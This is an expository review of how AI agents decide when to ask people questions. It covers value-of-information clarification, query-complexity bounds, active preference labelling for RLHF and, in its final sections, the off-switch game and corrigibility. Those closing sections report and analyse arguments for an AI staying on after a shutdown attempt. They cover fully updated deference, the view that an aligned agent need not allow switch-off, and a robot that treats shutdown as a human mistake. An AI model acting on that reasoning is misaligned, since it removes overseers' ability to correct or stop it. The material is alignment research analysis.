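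An agent may never be able to see some rewards. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent with three actions. One leads to gold and one to a snake. The third leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. Their algorithm tries the third action enough times to conclude that it probably won't see the result, then assumes the worst and takes the gold.

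An agent that assumed the worst from the start might never discover rewards that it could see with some effort. The algorithm therefore alternates between exploring to earn reward and exploring to make unseen rewards visible. Kazemipour and colleagues prove a bound on how much experience the algorithm needs, and it outperformed an earlier algorithm in more than four dozen benchmarks. In the extreme case, which *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls "hopeless", any policy could be optimal as far as the agent can tell. If no reward is ever visible, for example, the agent has nothing to gain by looking.

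### Clarify or commit

Language models make it easier to apply the one-step rule to ordinary requests, because they can suggest what a user might mean, what to ask and how the user might reply. *Value of Information* (January 2026) describes a framework that does this without extra training. At each turn, a model estimates the probability of each possible goal and proposes a few questions, each with a limited set of answers. For each answer, it predicts how likely the user is to give it and re-estimates the goal probabilities as if they had. The agent then uses the one-step rule to decide whether to ask the best question or act.

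The framework was tested on four tasks. (An agent identifies an animal from 100 possibilities, diagnoses one of 15 diseases, recommends one of three flights after seeing a user's earlier choices, or shops for a product from a vague description.)

Correctly identifying an animal earns a reward of 1 and a correct diagnosis earns 10, so the same penalty for each question matters much less in the medical task.

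Two conversations, each with a penalty of 0.05 per question, show why weighing the value of another question against its penalty is better than asking until the model is confident. In the animal game, the value-based agent guessed correctly after eight questions, although it was only 55% confident. A rule that waited for 90% confidence would have asked 17 questions. In the medical task, the model reached 90% confidence in a wrong diagnosis after nine questions. The value-based agent kept asking because a correct diagnosis was worth so much, and it had the right answer after 13.

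The next table gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores on the animal and medical tasks combined, after subtracting question costs. The comparison column shows the best alternative at each cost, found by searching over settings. The alternatives include asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, and asking until confidence reaches a set level.

| Cost per question | Value-based agent | Best tuned alternative |
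|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

The value-based agent asked too many questions at the two highest costs. With accurate probabilities, it would do at least as well on average as an agent that asks nothing, so the negative score suggests that the model's estimates of the answers' value were too high. The model's probabilities were in fact less reliable for diseases than for animals.

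Results with GPT-4.1 were also mixed. On the flight task, the value-based agent asked 1.5 questions on average and earned the same reward as a fixed policy that asked four. But on the animal and medical tasks, when the penalty for asking was lowest, always asking the maximum number of questions scored slightly higher than the value-based agent, 14.40 against 14.14. The value-based agent's main practical advantage is that nobody has to find the right number of questions or confidence level for each new task.

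### REVOIR

REVOIR, the assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, dates from September 2026 and works with goals that nobody has listed in advance. A user might ask who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, for example, without saying which version of the film they mean. REVOIR handles such a question as follows:

1. A language model writes five guesses at what the user means. These guesses, or "particles", stand in for the full range of possible intentions. The model scores how well each fits the conversation, and REVOIR turns the scores into weights that sum to one.
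2. The model proposes five questions. For each question, REVOIR simulates the answer that a user would give if each guess were true.
3. After each simulated answer, REVOIR updates its belief and drafts the reply it would then give. It estimates how good that reply would be, averages over the simulated answers and subtracts the costs of the question and answer. The question with the highest result sets the value of asking.
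4. REVOIR estimates the value of replying now. If the user will be able to correct a mistake, it includes what it would gain from the correction.
5. It asks if asking has the higher value, and otherwise replies. After an answer or a correction, it starts again with an updated belief.

The household planning tests mentioned earlier used cooking tasks in a text simulation, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences when it had examples of other users' preferences. Without them, it satisfied about 50% to 52%, still more than the fine-tuned policy's 44%. A system that always asked satisfied about as many as REVOIR did without examples, but it asked eleven times as many questions.

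REVOIR looks only one step ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. More reasoning does not solve the problem of when to ask. When GPT-5.4-mini decided for itself whether to ask, it asked very few questions at reasoning effort settings above low, and its answers did not consistently improve.

### Asking first or fixing it later

If the user can correct a mistake, an assistant may do better to act on its best guess. Suppose it gives its leading guess a probability of p, a question costs c, and a correction costs k, including any harm done before the user steps in. Suppose also that either a question or a correction would settle what the user wants. Asking first always costs c, while acting first costs (1 − p)k on average. The assistant should therefore act first when

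(1 − p)k < c.

If a request has two equally likely meanings and correcting a wrong guess takes the user no more effort than answering a question, acting first at least halves the user's expected effort. If a wrong guess would permanently delete a file, the harm far outweighs the effort of answering a question, so the assistant should ask.

REVOIR makes a similar comparison. The probability of a correction is one minus the weight of its leading guess. The table shows its results on ambiguous questions with a small Llama model, next to those of three other methods. REVOIR and the information-gain version were both run with their largest word budgets.

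| Method | Questions, no corrections possible | Questions, corrections possible | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Same system, maximising information gain | 9.1 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Ask until uncertainty falls below a threshold | 3.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Model decides for itself | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.6 |

When users could make corrections, the methods produced final answers of similar quality (0.54 to 0.57 out of 1), so REVOIR's advantage was that it required less effort from users. With its smallest word budget, REVOIR asked 1.0 questions when users could correct it, down from 1.9 when they could not, but the combined number of questions and corrections was 2.2.

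Language models simulated all the users in these tests. To check how realistic the simulated users were, nine people read some of the conversations and judged whether they would have accepted the final answer. Their judgements matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases, but they accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. In six cases, an answer that looked satisfactory conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users may let some mistakes stand, which would make acting first riskier than the simulation suggests.

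When the simulated user was inattentive and answered a fifth of REVOIR's questions with unhelpful replies such as "I don't remember exactly", REVOIR still gave the best answers of the methods tested in the setting where corrections were not possible.

### Putting attention, delay and error on one scale

The stopping rule works only if the cost and benefit of a question are measured in the same units. For a travel assistant, the unit could be money. Suppose a question takes half a minute of the user's time, which the user values at 25 cents. While the assistant waits for a reply, there is a 10% chance that the fare will rise by $20, so the delay costs $2 on average. Correcting a wrong booking would cost $150. The assistant should ask if the answer would reduce the chance of a wrong booking by more than 2.25/150, or 1.5 percentage points. Most of the cost comes from the delay, so a designer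 who counted only the user's time would make the assistant ask too often.

When each question carries a fixed penalty, the scale of the rewards affects whether the agent should ask. Multiplying every candidate reward function by ten leaves the best policy for the task itself unchanged, but it makes the penalty a tenth as large relative to the rewards. An agent that has inferred someone's rewards from behaviour, without learning their scale, may therefore know which option the person would prefer but have no basis for deciding whether to interrupt them.

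Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, give separate weights to the downsides of interrupting someone, asking them a question and carrying out an action. Their agent can also stay silent and wait for a better moment. It may act only within what the user has verifiably authorised, however large the expected benefit, and it can't treat the user's past behaviour as consent.

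The experiments with language models use simpler penalties for communication. The January framework applies the same penalty to every question, which its paper describes as a first approximation to the effort of answering. REVOIR lets the user set a word budget. Messages within the budget carry no penalty, and beyond it the penalty rises linearly, reaching 1 at twice the budget. A perfect answer also scores 1, so with a 50-word budget, writing a 100-word reply would cancel out the benefit of a perfect answer, which few users would realise when setting the budget.

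The token penalty for asking can also rise as a conversation goes on. Dutta and colleagues set it at 24 tokens for a first question about the style of a product description, 48 for a second and 72 for a third. An automatic check then tested the description's length and format but not its tone. After tuning, a policy that gave most weight to format and least to tone passed in 37.5% of new tasks, compared with about 4% for a policy that asked nothing, but it used roughly twice as many tokens. If the designers had put more weight on tone, the policy would have used tokens on answers that could not affect its score.

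### When the cost is wrong

In the example with 55% answers, setting the cost of a question too low can leave the agent worse off than if it had never asked. Suppose a question really costs 0.15, but the agent's designer sets the cost at 0.05. The agent waits for a lead of seven and asks about 42 questions on average. Its choice is then worth 6.85, but the questions cost 6.36, leaving 0.49. It would have got 3 by taking C without asking. If the designer had instead set the cost too high, at 0.20, the agent would have taken C at once and got only 0.02 less than with the best policy.

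Setting the cost too high can lower the agent's payoff. If a question costs 0.05, an agent that assumes 0.20 gets 3 when it could have had 4.73. The loss from asking too little is at most the value of perfect information, which is 7 here, but the loss from asking too much has no limit, because the agent can keep using up people's time after the answers have stopped being worth it. A cap on the number of questions limits that loss even when nobody knows the right cost.

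## How many queries are needed, and how many does careful choice save?

A designer who caps the number of questions needs some idea of how many the task requires. Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions without mistakes. After n answers, the agent has heard one of at most 2ⁿ possible sequences, so the answers can lead it to at most 2ⁿ different policies. If the candidate reward functions require N different policies, the agent needs at least log₂ N questions in the worst case.

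N can be much smaller than the number of candidates. With 1,024 candidates, finding the true one takes at least ten questions. But if only four policies are ever best, and each is best for 256 of the candidates, two questions can be enough to identify the best policy.

The agent reaches the minimum only if its questions can split the remaining cases evenly. If it can only ask "Is it this one?", it may need 1,023 questions to find one candidate among 1,024. The minimum applies to the worst case, and the average can be lower when some cases are much more likely than others. In the Minecraft experiments, telling apart all 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses would take at least 1,329 yes-or-no answers, but an assistant that knows what houses usually look like would usually need far fewer.

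### What noise does to the count

A perfect yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit of information, and a noisy answer provides less. The table shows the approximate minimum number of queries needed to pick one of 1,024 equally likely policies almost without error, if mistakes in the answers are independent.

| Answer is right | Most bits per answer | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10 |
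| 80% | 0.278 | 36 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 344 |
| 55% | 0.0072 | 1,384 |

When a person's accuracy falls from 60% to 55%, their advantage over guessing halves and the number of answers the agent needs quadruples. People are less accurate when the options' rewards are close. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, someone comparing two options whose rewards differ by 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and the agent needs about six answers per bit. If the difference is 0.1, the person is right 52.5% of the time, and the agent needs about 555 answers per bit. The number of answers needed is therefore roughly proportional to one over the square of the difference in reward.

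### Queries, episodes and regret

Formal results on learning from preferences use several measures. The number of queries measures the person's work, and the number of episodes (complete runs through the task) measures the agent's practice. Regret is the total reward the agent loses while it learns. An agent that asked before every action might have little regret but would exhaust the person answering.

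Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate queries from episodes. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features with unknown weights, and that a person compares pairs of trajectories. To find a policy within ε of the best return, their algorithm needs a number of queries of the order of

κ²d²/ε²,

leaving out logarithms, the episode length and limits on the size of the features and weights. In an MDP with S states and A actions, it needs about (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² pairs of trajectories. A robot in a larger building may therefore need more practice but no more questions, as long as the same features determine its reward.

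The ε² comes from noise in the comparisons, which means that a tenfold gain in accuracy takes a hundred times as many queries. If the agent could ask about one weight at a time and get perfect answers, it could repeatedly halve the range of possible values, and the same gain would take only three or four more questions per weight.

The factor κ reflects how little the agent learns about the size of the difference between two trajectories when one is so much better that a person will almost always pick it. If no trajectory returns more than r, κ is 2 + eʳ + e⁻ʳ, which is about 5 for r = 1 and about 22,000 for r = 10. (The paper's formula has 2r in place of r, but the version here follows from the paper's definition of κ.) Comparing single actions helps, because one action usually changes the return by only a small fraction of its total.

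The algorithm explores before it makes any queries. It looks for pairs of policies whose features differ in ways that earlier pairs did not cover, runs them, and then sends all the resulting pairs of trajectories to people at once. Several people can therefore work in parallel, and the same trajectories can be reused to learn other reward functions. The algorithm in Kong (2023), *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, also explores first, but then queries a teacher for the rewards of a few state–action pairs.

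*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) describes an interface that lets an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learn from comparisons. When the algorithm requests the reward for a trajectory, the interface checks whether all the reward functions that still fit the answers give it roughly the same value. If so, it returns that value. Otherwise, it asks people to compare the trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory, repeating the question to average out the noise. The algorithm needs no more episodes than it would with visible rewards. The number of queries is at most of the order of d²/(α²g²), where d now measures the complexity of the reward class, g is the error in rewards that the algorithm can tolerate, and α, the reciprocal of κ, is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into choice probabilities.

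Wang and colleagues also prove that perfectly reliable comparisons can leave the best policy undetermined. Suppose one route always has a middling outcome and another is equally likely to have a good or a bad one. A person who never makes mistakes ranks the three outcomes in the same order whichever route they prefer, so the agent can't tell which route is better. If the person sometimes errs, and errs more often when outcomes are close, the agent can infer how far apart the outcomes are from how often the person chooses each one. The person could also resolve this by saying which route they prefer, but in this model they compare only trajectories that the agent has produced.

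### A theorem about when to ask

An agent that needs only to choose the best option can stop asking earlier if that option is clearly better than the rest. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, prove this for a repeated choice. In each round, the agent sees a context x, such as a user's prompt, drawn at random from a fixed distribution. It picks two of A possible responses, y₁ and y₂, and decides whether to ask a person which is better. Their Theorem 5.1 makes these assumptions:

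- The reward is r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), where φ lists d known features and θ is an unknown vector of weights. The features have bounded length, and θ has length at most B.
- The person prefers y₁ with probability μ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where μ is a known function whose slope is never below some α > 0.
- In every context, each response that is not the best falls short of the best by at least Δ > 0.

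Let v = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂), and let Σ be λI plus the sum of vvᵀ over all past queries. The agent's uncertainty about the comparison is u = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), and it asks only if u exceeds a threshold Γ. Writing Õ for a quantity up to logarithmic factors, none of which depends on the number of rounds T, the agent uses the settings λ = 1/B², Γ = Õ(Δ/√d), a confidence width w = Õ(√d/α) and a learning rate η = Õ(√(Γ² log A / d)). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

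regret over T rounds = Õ(d²/Δ), and number of queries = Õ(d²/Δ²).

Neither limit grows with T, so the agent eventually stops asking for good. The proof has four steps:

1. With high probability, the agent's estimate of the reward difference between y₁ and y₂ is wrong by at most wu.
2. The agent provisionally picks the y₁ with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the estimate plus wu. If u is at most Γ, this response is at most 2wΓ worse than the best. The settings make 2wΓ less than Δ, and every response other than the best is worse by at least Δ. The agent has therefore picked the best one and loses nothing by not asking.
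3. If u is above Γ, the agent asks, and the answer reduces its uncertainty about similar comparisons. With d features, this can happen only about d/Γ² times, which is d²/Δ².
4. Only the rounds with queries contribute regret. Their total is about w√(d × number of queries), which is d²/Δ.

Halving the gap Δ or doubling the number of features quadruples the limit on the number of queries. A large gap helps because the agent can become sure of its choice while still quite unsure of the rewards. The regret counts only y₁, since y₂ is a random response used for comparison.

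Setting the threshold requires the agent to know Δ in advance, which is a strong requirement. An earlier algorithm, from *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023), doesn't need Δ. It keeps every preference function that fits the answers so far and queries only when these functions disagree about the best option. Its limit on queries also grows as 1/Δ², but it includes a factor of A³, where A is the number of options, which is impractical when the options are all the responses a chatbot might write.

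Sekhari and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of queries. For any algorithm with the best possible worst-case regret, there is a problem with gap Δ = √(A/T) in which it must make at least on the order of A/Δ² queries. This number is proportional to T, so the agent must query in a substantial share of rounds. No such algorithm can therefore save many queries in every problem, but a worst-case bound doesn't show how many careful choice saves in an easy one. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) therefore gives a limit on labels that depends on how difficult the particular problem is.

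An algorithm can also waste questions by choosing them optimistically, in the hope that an untested response is excellent. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves this for some existing strategies and proposes one that directs questions at the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy.

### Regret without queries

In a repeated assistance game, the assistant learns from what the person does instead of asking questions. In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues published algorithms whose regret, measured against the 63% benchmark mentioned earlier, grows no faster than about T^(3/4) over T rounds. If the person and the assistant start with a shared code that maps sequences of human actions to assistant policies, the rate improves to about √T, which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants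 and logarithms, the average regret per round after 10,000 rounds would be 0.1 without the code and 0.01 with it.

The person's preferences may change from round to round, as long as the changes don't depend on earlier play. The assistant sees the reward after each round but not the preference behind it. The person, like the assistant, has to follow an algorithm, and it must rarely change policy so that the assistant has time to adapt. So these limits don't translate into a number of questions for an ordinary user.

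### Saving labels for language models

Chatbot developers collect comparisons on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two responses to a prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write responses that score well with the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. In both cases, someone has to provide each comparison.

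Early results on choosing comparisons were mixed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues asked people about the video clips on which several reward models disagreed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than asking about random clips.

In 2024, Ji and colleagues tested a version of their method on a language model with 7 billion parameters. The method asked for a label only when the model predicted similar rewards for both responses. When the model was confident, it trained on its own prediction, called a pseudo-label. (The paper prints this rule with the inequality reversed, but its query counts fit the rule as stated here.) The scores are averages over six standard benchmarks.

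| Training | Labels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped partway | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, all data | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Selected labels only | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.44 to 58.50 |
| Selected labels and pseudo-labels | 32,000 | 59.01 |

The full method beat DPO with about half the labels. But DPO without any selection had almost reached its final score after 35,700 labels, and selection without pseudo-labels scored slightly lower than that. A pseudo-label contains no new information about what people want, because the model computes it from what it has already learned. The advantage therefore came mostly from how the model was trained rather than from better questions. The full method did much better than DPO on a test of truthfulness but worse on mathematics and general knowledge.

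Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report much larger savings in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, and their method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match standard RLHF with 200,000. They put earlier savings from active exploration at two to five times. By extending the fitted curves, they project that a million labels would be as effective as a billion, but they did not run an experiment of that size.

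Their method updates the chatbot and the reward model after every 64 comparisons, whereas the standard version collects all its labels on responses from the original chatbot. The chatbot writes 16 responses to each prompt. For each pair of responses, an ensemble of 100 small networks predicts how likely a person is to prefer one to the other, and the method requests a label for the pair on which the predictions vary most across the networks. When a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the pair "positive" and "Neutral" scored higher on this measure than "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", a comparison that would have given the model almost no information.

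Some of the tenfold saving comes from continual updating. A version that updated continually but picked pairs at random also did much better than standard RLHF, though not as well as the full method. The ensemble added less than 5% to the number of parameters, but writing 16 responses per prompt takes more computation than writing two. A reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices and also judged the results, so the savings with real people could be different.

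### Uncertain pairs and unequal pairs

A language model may not learn most from the comparisons it is least sure of. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected responses to each prompt from 30 models and compared rules for choosing which two an AI judge would label. They then used the comparisons from each rule to fine-tune a chatbot with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The gains are in percentage points.

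| How the rule chose a pair | Responses judged per prompt | Gain, chatbot | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two responses that could each be the best | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One that could be the best, one that could be the worst | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst after judging all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
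| A large model's response and a small model's | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

For the chatbot, asking about the most uncertain pairs of responses worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Choosing pairs with a large expected difference in quality worked much better, and 5,000 to 10,000 of these produced a better chatbot than 60,000 random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues explain that two strong responses give a noisy training signal, while a strong and a weak response give a clear example of what to do and what to avoid.

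The rule in the last row uses no labels and treats the larger model's response as the better one. It had the highest chatbot score, which suggests that DPO benefits from such pairs as examples, even when the preferred response is predictable and so reveals little about the objective. However, the rule did badly for reward models and lost much of its advantage with two other fine-tuning methods. Reward models also needed about 40,000 labels to match training on the full original set, more than the chatbot needed.

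These savings are in labels, not computation. The team generated and judged all the responses in advance to compare the rules, and even in ordinary use the method needs responses from 30 models for every prompt.

### When random choice does as well

In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues found no consistent benefit from active selection. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters, using DPO on responses that the models wrote during training. The active method first picked the prompts for which the model's responses were least predictable, then the pairs of responses with the largest predicted difference in reward. AI judges provided the same number of labels for active and random selection. Compared with random selection, the active method did not reliably increase how often judges preferred the trained model to the original, and each round of labelling and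 training took about 20 times as long.

Active selection did help in one case, when training Gemma-2B to be harmless. Random selection lowered the model's average benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, because some runs collapsed, while active selection left accuracy almost unchanged. The difference was much smaller with stronger models.

Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model needs little steering after pretraining, and that its responses are varied enough for random pairs to be informative. They tested only one active method, so a better measure of uncertainty might have changed the result. A model's response to a request for a poem can be hard to predict simply because there are many ways to write a good poem, even when there is little uncertainty about what people prefer. The DeepMind study used an ensemble to measure disagreement about preferences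 more directly. But the two studies also used different models, data and training methods, so they don't establish why one found a large benefit and the other found none.

Choosing questions in batches can also waste queries. If an agent picks its 64 most uncertain questions before it hears any answers, many of them may be nearly identical. If the person answering makes no mistakes, 64 copies of one yes-or-no question provide no more information than one copy. Random selection tends to avoid such repetition without extra work. The DeepMind method limits it by asking about only one pair per prompt and never reusing a prompt.

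Deliberately choosing varied examples doesn't always help, however. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes classifiers that detect hate speech on TikTok. Two established selection methods did worse than random choice on posts that a language model had already filtered for relevance. The paper's explanation is that the remaining posts had little meaningful variety. Active selection might still be useful in an unfiltered collection, where finding relevant posts is part of the problem.

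### Human labels and AI labels

Replacing human labellers with language models may save more money than choosing questions carefully. In the hate-speech experiments, the models' labels cost a tenth as much as human labels and led to better classifiers in three of four cases. This worked only when the labelling task was split into parts, rather than posed as one overall judgement. The study still relied on people for the evaluation standard.

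If an AI judge's labels cost a tenth as much as a person's and its errors are independent, it has to be right only about 60% of the time to provide as much information per dollar as a person who is right 80% of the time. But an AI judge may make the same mistake every time, and then more labels only make the agent more confident in the wrong objective. Most of the language-model labels in the hate-speech study led to classifiers that tended to raise false alarms. In the experiments by Oh and colleagues, models trained with a weak judge often won more than 90% of the comparisons it judged while their benchmark accuracy fell by over 10 points.

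Developers can also have the system do some of the labeling. *CoAct* (2026) defines a form of preference learning in which the system sends selected pairs to a trusted source of labels, such as a person, and adds labels it generates itself. The pseudo-labels in the 2024 experiment were an early version of this.

Careful selection saves less money when labels are cheap. Suppose a selection method reduces the number of labels needed from 60,000 to 10,000. At $1 per label, it saves $50,000. With an AI judge at 10 cents per label, it saves $5,000, and the extra computation could cost more than that.

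## Does an unsure agent have reason to accept correction, and what can defeat that reason?

In most of the examples so far, people answered an agent's questions. People may also step in unasked, by telling the agent to stop or reaching for its off switch. An agent that is certain of its objective learns nothing about it from this, and would already have stopped if stopping were best. An unsure agent can learn about its objective from the attempt, as it would from an answer, and the value of that information can give it a reason not to interfere with the switch.

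### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that could take an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, while the robot has only a belief about it, but both aim for the highest return to the person. The robot moves first and has three choices:

- act at once, which returns U;
- switch itself off, which returns 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it, for U, or switch the robot off, for 0.

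A person who never errs allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting returns E[max(U, 0)] on average. A robot that doesn't wait has to choose before it learns anything, and the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0). The difference,

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

is the value of learning whether U is positive. By Good's argument, it is never negative. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks that the action might help but might also do harm.

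In the running example, option A returns 10 under one candidate objective and −6 under the other. If both are equally likely, acting returns 2 on average and waiting returns 5, so the robot should be willing to give up as much as 3 to keep the switch working.

The switch has this value because the person's decision depends on U. If only a lightning strike could switch the robot off, with a 10% chance of hitting it while it waited, waiting would have an expected value of 1.8 and the robot should act at once.

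### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever candidate is true. If U is 10, the person allows the action with probability 1 − e. If U is −6, the person allows it with probability e. Waiting then returns

½ × 10(1 − e) − ½ × 6e = 5 − 8e,

which is more than 2 only if e is below 0.375.

This is consistent with the theorem that a free answer can't lower the expected return, because waiting in this game means obeying the answer as well as hearing it. A robot that could hear the answer and then overrule it would expect the larger of 2 and 5 − 8e. After hearing "stop", it would assign probability e to U being 10, so it would expect 16e − 6 from acting anyway. That is positive when e is above 0.375, which is also when a robot that has to obey does better by not waiting.

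Designers sometimes want an agent that does not accept correction from its user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch.

People may also err more often when less is at stake. Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and let the robot's belief about U be a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is then

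σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction),

where π′ is the slope of π and a correction is any decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot is less sure and when the person's approval depends more closely on U. The second is what the robot would lose if the corrections were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers every other belief and pattern of error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

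### How the reason fades

As the robot becomes surer that the action is good, it has less to gain by waiting.

| Belief that U is 10 | Act at once | Wait for someone who never errs | Gain from waiting | Waiting is best if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 80% | 6.8 | 8 | 1.2 | 13% |
| 95% | 9.2 | 9.5 | 0.3 | 3.1% |
| 99% | 9.84 | 9.9 | 0.06 | 0.6% |

If the agent is 95% confident that its action is good, even a person who errs 5% of the time is too unreliable to make waiting worthwhile. Waiting has an expected value of 0.95 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.05 × 6 = 9.01, compared with 9.2 for acting. On average, the person would prevent harm worth 0.285 but block good worth 0.475.

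Asking for permission also takes up people's time. If each request reduces the payoff by 1, the robot should ask at 50% or 80% confidence but not at 95%, even if the person is never wrong.

A designer could try to preserve the incentive by making the robot less sure than its evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this made the robot more willing to wait but less useful. The average return was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty lowered the return more when the robot had many actions to choose from.

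### More than one round

The original game ends after one decision, so a robot that switches itself off gives up nothing later. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) considers a game of 100 rounds with two actions. (A "corrigible" agent is one that lets people correct it.) The robot proposes the first action, and the person tells it to shut down. The robot correctly concludes that this action is harmful, but it still knows nothing about the second one. If the second action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 each time, staying on to propose it is worth 495 over the remaining 99 rounds, so the robot pauses instead of shutting down.

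Letting the person say "wait" as well as "shut down" solves this problem. A person who thinks the robot could still be useful will say "wait", so "shut down" now implies that no action is worth taking. But over many rounds the robot may propose long plans, which people are more likely to misjudge. It could ask about each small step instead, but few people would keep a household robot that asked permission to pick up every mug. Under the best policy, the robot will therefore sometimes act without asking.

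Freedman and Gleave find their robots' failures somewhat reassuring, because the robots mostly pause or fall back on something cautious and are unlikely to carry out the plan that the person has just rejected.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only by letting the person use the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has developed this into a general objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference.

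In the running example, the robot proposes A, and the person reaches for the switch if the second candidate objective is true. If the robot then shuts down, people achieve some return v without it. If it stays on, it can infer from the attempt that the second candidate is true and do B, which returns 10. A robot that obeys therefore expects 5 + v/2, while one that learns from the attempt but stays on expects 10. Obeying is at least as good only if v is at least 10, which means that people do as well alone as the robot would once it knew their objective. If v is lower, the robot has reason to learn from the person's reaction but not to shut down.

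Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People try to shut it down and point out that only they know their favourite colour. The AI asks them, they say red, and it carries on with red paperclips.

The robot already has a reason to protect itself if it expects to be able to learn the objective later. Cohen's argument about information gain implies that once no further evidence is worth gathering, the robot will act on the average of the objectives it still considers possible as if that average were a known objective. Making people's behaviour uninformative would not help, because the robot would then have no reason to defer to them.

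### Replies to the objection

Astral Codex Ten also published a short debate between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game. Russell pointed out that "keep observing" is an action the robot could propose, so unless it is certain that people would allow this, it should let them decide. That follows from the theorem if people never err, but it gives the robot only a weak reason to ask. In the A and B example, staying on and learning returns 10 under both candidates, so the robot is already certain that a person who never errs would agree. It gains nothing by asking, and if there is any chance of a mistaken refusal, it does better not to ask.

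Russell also objected that the paperclip story requires a prior that gives zero probability to what people really want. Suppose instead that the prior contained an objective close enough to the true one that pursuing it would give people 99.9% of the achievable value. They would probably still be much better off than if they relied on their own efforts.

Yudkowsky replied that no such prior is available. He expects that, under any rule people now know how to state, the robot would stop gathering evidence while its average was still far from human values. According to Astral Codex Ten, the central disagreement is whether the AI could end up with a model of what people want that is wrong and that nobody can correct.

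Russell's 99.9% is an assumption about the result, and optimising a reward function that looks close to the true one may not achieve that result. If two reward functions differ by at most ε everywhere, a policy that is optimal for one loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) under the other. But a powerful optimiser will search for the states with the highest reward under its own function, and the error may be largest there.

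Rohin Shah considers it acceptable that an agent of this kind might not let people switch it off. Similarly, parents who want the best for their toddler shouldn't comply if the toddler, in a rage, wishes them dead. Shah also expects such an agent to be patient about learning. If it had a billion years to use what it learned, waiting a thousand years would be worthwhile for anything more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the result.

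On this view, an agent can be aligned with people without being correctable by them. The A and B example supports this, because the robot gives the person exactly what they want by refusing to shut down and doing B. But the argument requires designers to correctly specify both the candidate objectives and how people's behaviour reflects them. Shah says that nobody knows how to do this, and that even a small mistake might be disastrous.

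### When the true objective is missing

Suppose A, B and C would all actually return −20, so the robot should shut down, which returns 0. The robot gives this possibility a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise under Bayes' rule. C returns 3 under both objectives the robot considers possible, so it prefers C to shutting down whatever the person does. It can interpret an attempt to switch it off only as a mistake or as a hint about A and B.

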